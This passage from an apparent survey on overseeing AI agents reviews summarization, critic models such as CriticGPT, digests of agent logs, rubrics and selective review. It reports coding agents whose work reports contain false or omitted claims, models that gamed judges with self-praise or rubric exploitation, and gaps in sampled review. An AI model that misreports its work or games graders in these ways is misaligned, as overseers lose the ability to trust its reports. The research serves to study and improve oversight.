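Above the lowest level, contractors judged a summary only against the lower-level summaries it condensed. If one of those was wrong, they would approve a summary that faithfully repeated the mistake. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage, so its summary described a marriage proposal.

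Such errors spread upward, and summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. Omissions add up too. If each of four rounds of summarizing kept 90% of the important facts, only 66% would reach the final summary (0.9^4). Some facts also look unimportant until a reader puts them together, like clues in a mystery. In the online shop example, a summary of one part of the log might mention the original pricing function and a summary of another part might mention the new one, without either showing that the new function is a copy of the original.

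Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the original text when a summary seems confusing. They didn't do this themselves because their model could read only short texts and because it would have made the contractors' task harder.

### Critics that point out flaws

A second model can read the work and point out possible flaws to the rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked contractors to find faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human author had deliberately made hard to notice. In one condition, the contractors also saw eight model-written criticisms.

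| Measure | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Contractors' criticisms that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which contractors found any fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

With help, contractors made more criticisms, and about the same share of them were invalid, so the number of invalid criticisms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. Even with help, they missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

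McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to criticize computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and rated criticisms of the programs, partly by whether they caught the planted bug. Once trained, CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

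The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When other raters re-reviewed "flawless" answers without criticisms, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The first group contained only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference reflects how well it picked out bad answers as well as how much its criticisms helped people judge them.

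Critics have helped less with difficult work. When contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs worked, without running them, an early critic made no significant difference. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognizing poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, so a critic may leave out flaws it can detect.

A critic that sees only the reply lacks the same information as the rater, so it can't tell whether a chatbot found a number by searching or made it up. Neither team trained a chatbot on the assisted ratings to see whether it behaved better. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but warned that critics could add consistent biases of their own.

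### Condensed logs

Coding agents already summarize their own work in a report they write when they finish. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median report made four claims, and on average a report referred to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 435 reports from the same collection and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent reported that its fix ensured a database's tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. A report can also mislead by omission. The agent that copied the pricing function could truthfully write "Added the student discount; all tests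 pass" without mentioning the copy.

One approach is to change the summary that reviewers see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of handmade summary by asking 12 people whether a web agent's answers were right. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

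The researchers then linked the checklist to the full log and tested it on 12 new people. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary log, which isn't a meaningful difference in a study this small. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the linked checklist and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The checklist relied on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark.

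Other displays have done better on narrower questions. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about agents' work correctly 95% of the time with a visual digest, compared with 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds instead of 100. But a rater deciding whether to approve a log isn't given a specific question, and so has to work out what to look for first.

Digests can help model reviewers too. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that summarizing individual actions and then combining the summaries helped models detect harmful tasks, with a larger gain for the stronger model. *PRInTS* (2025) trains a reward model to score an agent's steps using a running summary that the reward model writes itself. If that summary drops an important fact, the reward model can't take it into account when scoring later steps.

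Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use ordinary software instead of a model to produce the digest. The software groups each request with the actions and results that followed, and links every item to its source. The team tested this on 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. Eight models tried to identify that decision from the record before the objection. Seven scored higher with the organized record, but the best score was still only about 0.52 out of 1.

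### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, which tells a rater what to check. As the *VitaBench* results showed, a checklist can greatly improve a model's judgment of a long log. To turn the verdicts into a reward, developers usually add up the weights of the criteria that the work meets:

reward = (total weight of criteria met) / (total positive weight)

Behaviors to avoid can have negative weights, and the score is kept between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose using the shop's existing pricing function is worth 4, and six easier criteria, such as clear comments, are worth 1 each. An agent that copies the function but meets all six easier criteria scores 6/10, or 0.6. An agent that uses the existing function but meets only one easier criterion scores 0.5. Giving credit for a group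 of criteria only when the work meets all of them can prevent this.

A rubric also misses whatever its author didn't think of. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, but *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods adapt only to behavior the model has already shown. It tries instead to expose weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random selection of the criteria, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This makes the listed criteria harder to game but doesn't add missing ones.

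### Reading a few cases in full

Raters can read a few cases thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agent logs, 20 of which contain a serious hidden fault, and 40 hours of a reviewer's time. At four hours per log, the reviewer can read ten. Ten logs chosen at random from the full set would include 0.2 faulty ones on average. If a model first flags 50 logs that include 10 of the 20 faulty ones, ten logs chosen at random from those 50 would include 2 on average.

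McAleese and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they prioritized answers whose criticisms a reward model scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones. Models can also read selectively. The judge in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) surveys several logs, searches them for key claims and reads short stretches in full. It is instructed to check what the tools returned and not to rely on the agent's reasoning.

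In the invented example, the reviewer would never see the ten faulty logs that the model failed to flag. Reading some logs at random would give an estimate of how many such faults there are, but wouldn't do much to discourage them. Hiding an installation error gained 3.8 in the earlier example, so if reviewers read 1% of logs and caught every hidden error in them, the penalty for each would have to exceed 380 to outweigh that gain.

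### Looking good in the summary

A digest, a criticism or a list of flagged cases is itself a slice, and a model often chooses what goes into it. An agent trained on ratings of digests could learn to do work that looks good in a digest, or to write things that the summarizer repeats.

Models have learned similar tricks against judges that read their output directly. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON added claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers had to write a principle against this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models trained on rubrics that fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of themselves.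 But in one test that Yang and colleagues cite, fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

None of these cases involved a separate digest. A direct test would be to train an agent on ratings of digests and regularly have other raters judge the full logs. If the digest ratings kept rising while the full-log ratings stalled or fell, the agent would be learning to look good in the digest. *Rubric Dropout* used this kind of check for rubrics. It compared the training reward with a quality measure not used in training and found that models did game the rubrics.

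Developers can also check a report against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting faults. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A weaker checker may accept too many claims. The smaller model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%.

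The detector was scored on agents that hadn't trained against it, and its score might fall on agents that had. It also checks only the claims a report makes, so it wouldn't flag a truthful report that left out the copied pricing function. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes digests extracted from the log, with each item linked to particular steps, but leaves tests with human reviewers to later work. The links make it quick to check the items in a digest, but someone still has to read part of the log without the digest to find what it omits.

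The table compares these remedies with those from earlier sections. Critics and rubrics have their own rows because they mainly help raters notice flaws in what they can already see.

| What the rater lacks | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier context in a chat | Quote the user's request or give a short history | A little more reading; an old request can mislead | Moderate for agreement among human raters; effect on training unknown |
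| Earlier context in a long text | Judge pieces, then summaries of them | Many small ratings; errors spread upward | Moderate: people checked a trained model's summaries against whole books |
| Later consequences | Simulate them before the rating | Building a realistic simulator | Moderate for shopping advice; weak for complex decisions |
| Later consequences | Have an overseer forecast them, as in MONA | Careful judgment of every action | Weak outside small, designed tasks |
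| Hidden work | Digest linked to the full log | Making the digest and following its links | Mixed: faster review, but no clear gain in people's overall verdicts |
| Hidden work | Read selected logs in full | About four hours per long log | Limited: targeting finds more faults, but its effect on training is untested |
| Attention to visible flaws | Model critic | More false alarms to check | Good for finding flaws; effect on training untested |
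| Clear criteria | Rubric | Writing and updating the criteria | Good for model judges' accuracy on one benchmark; trained models can game it |
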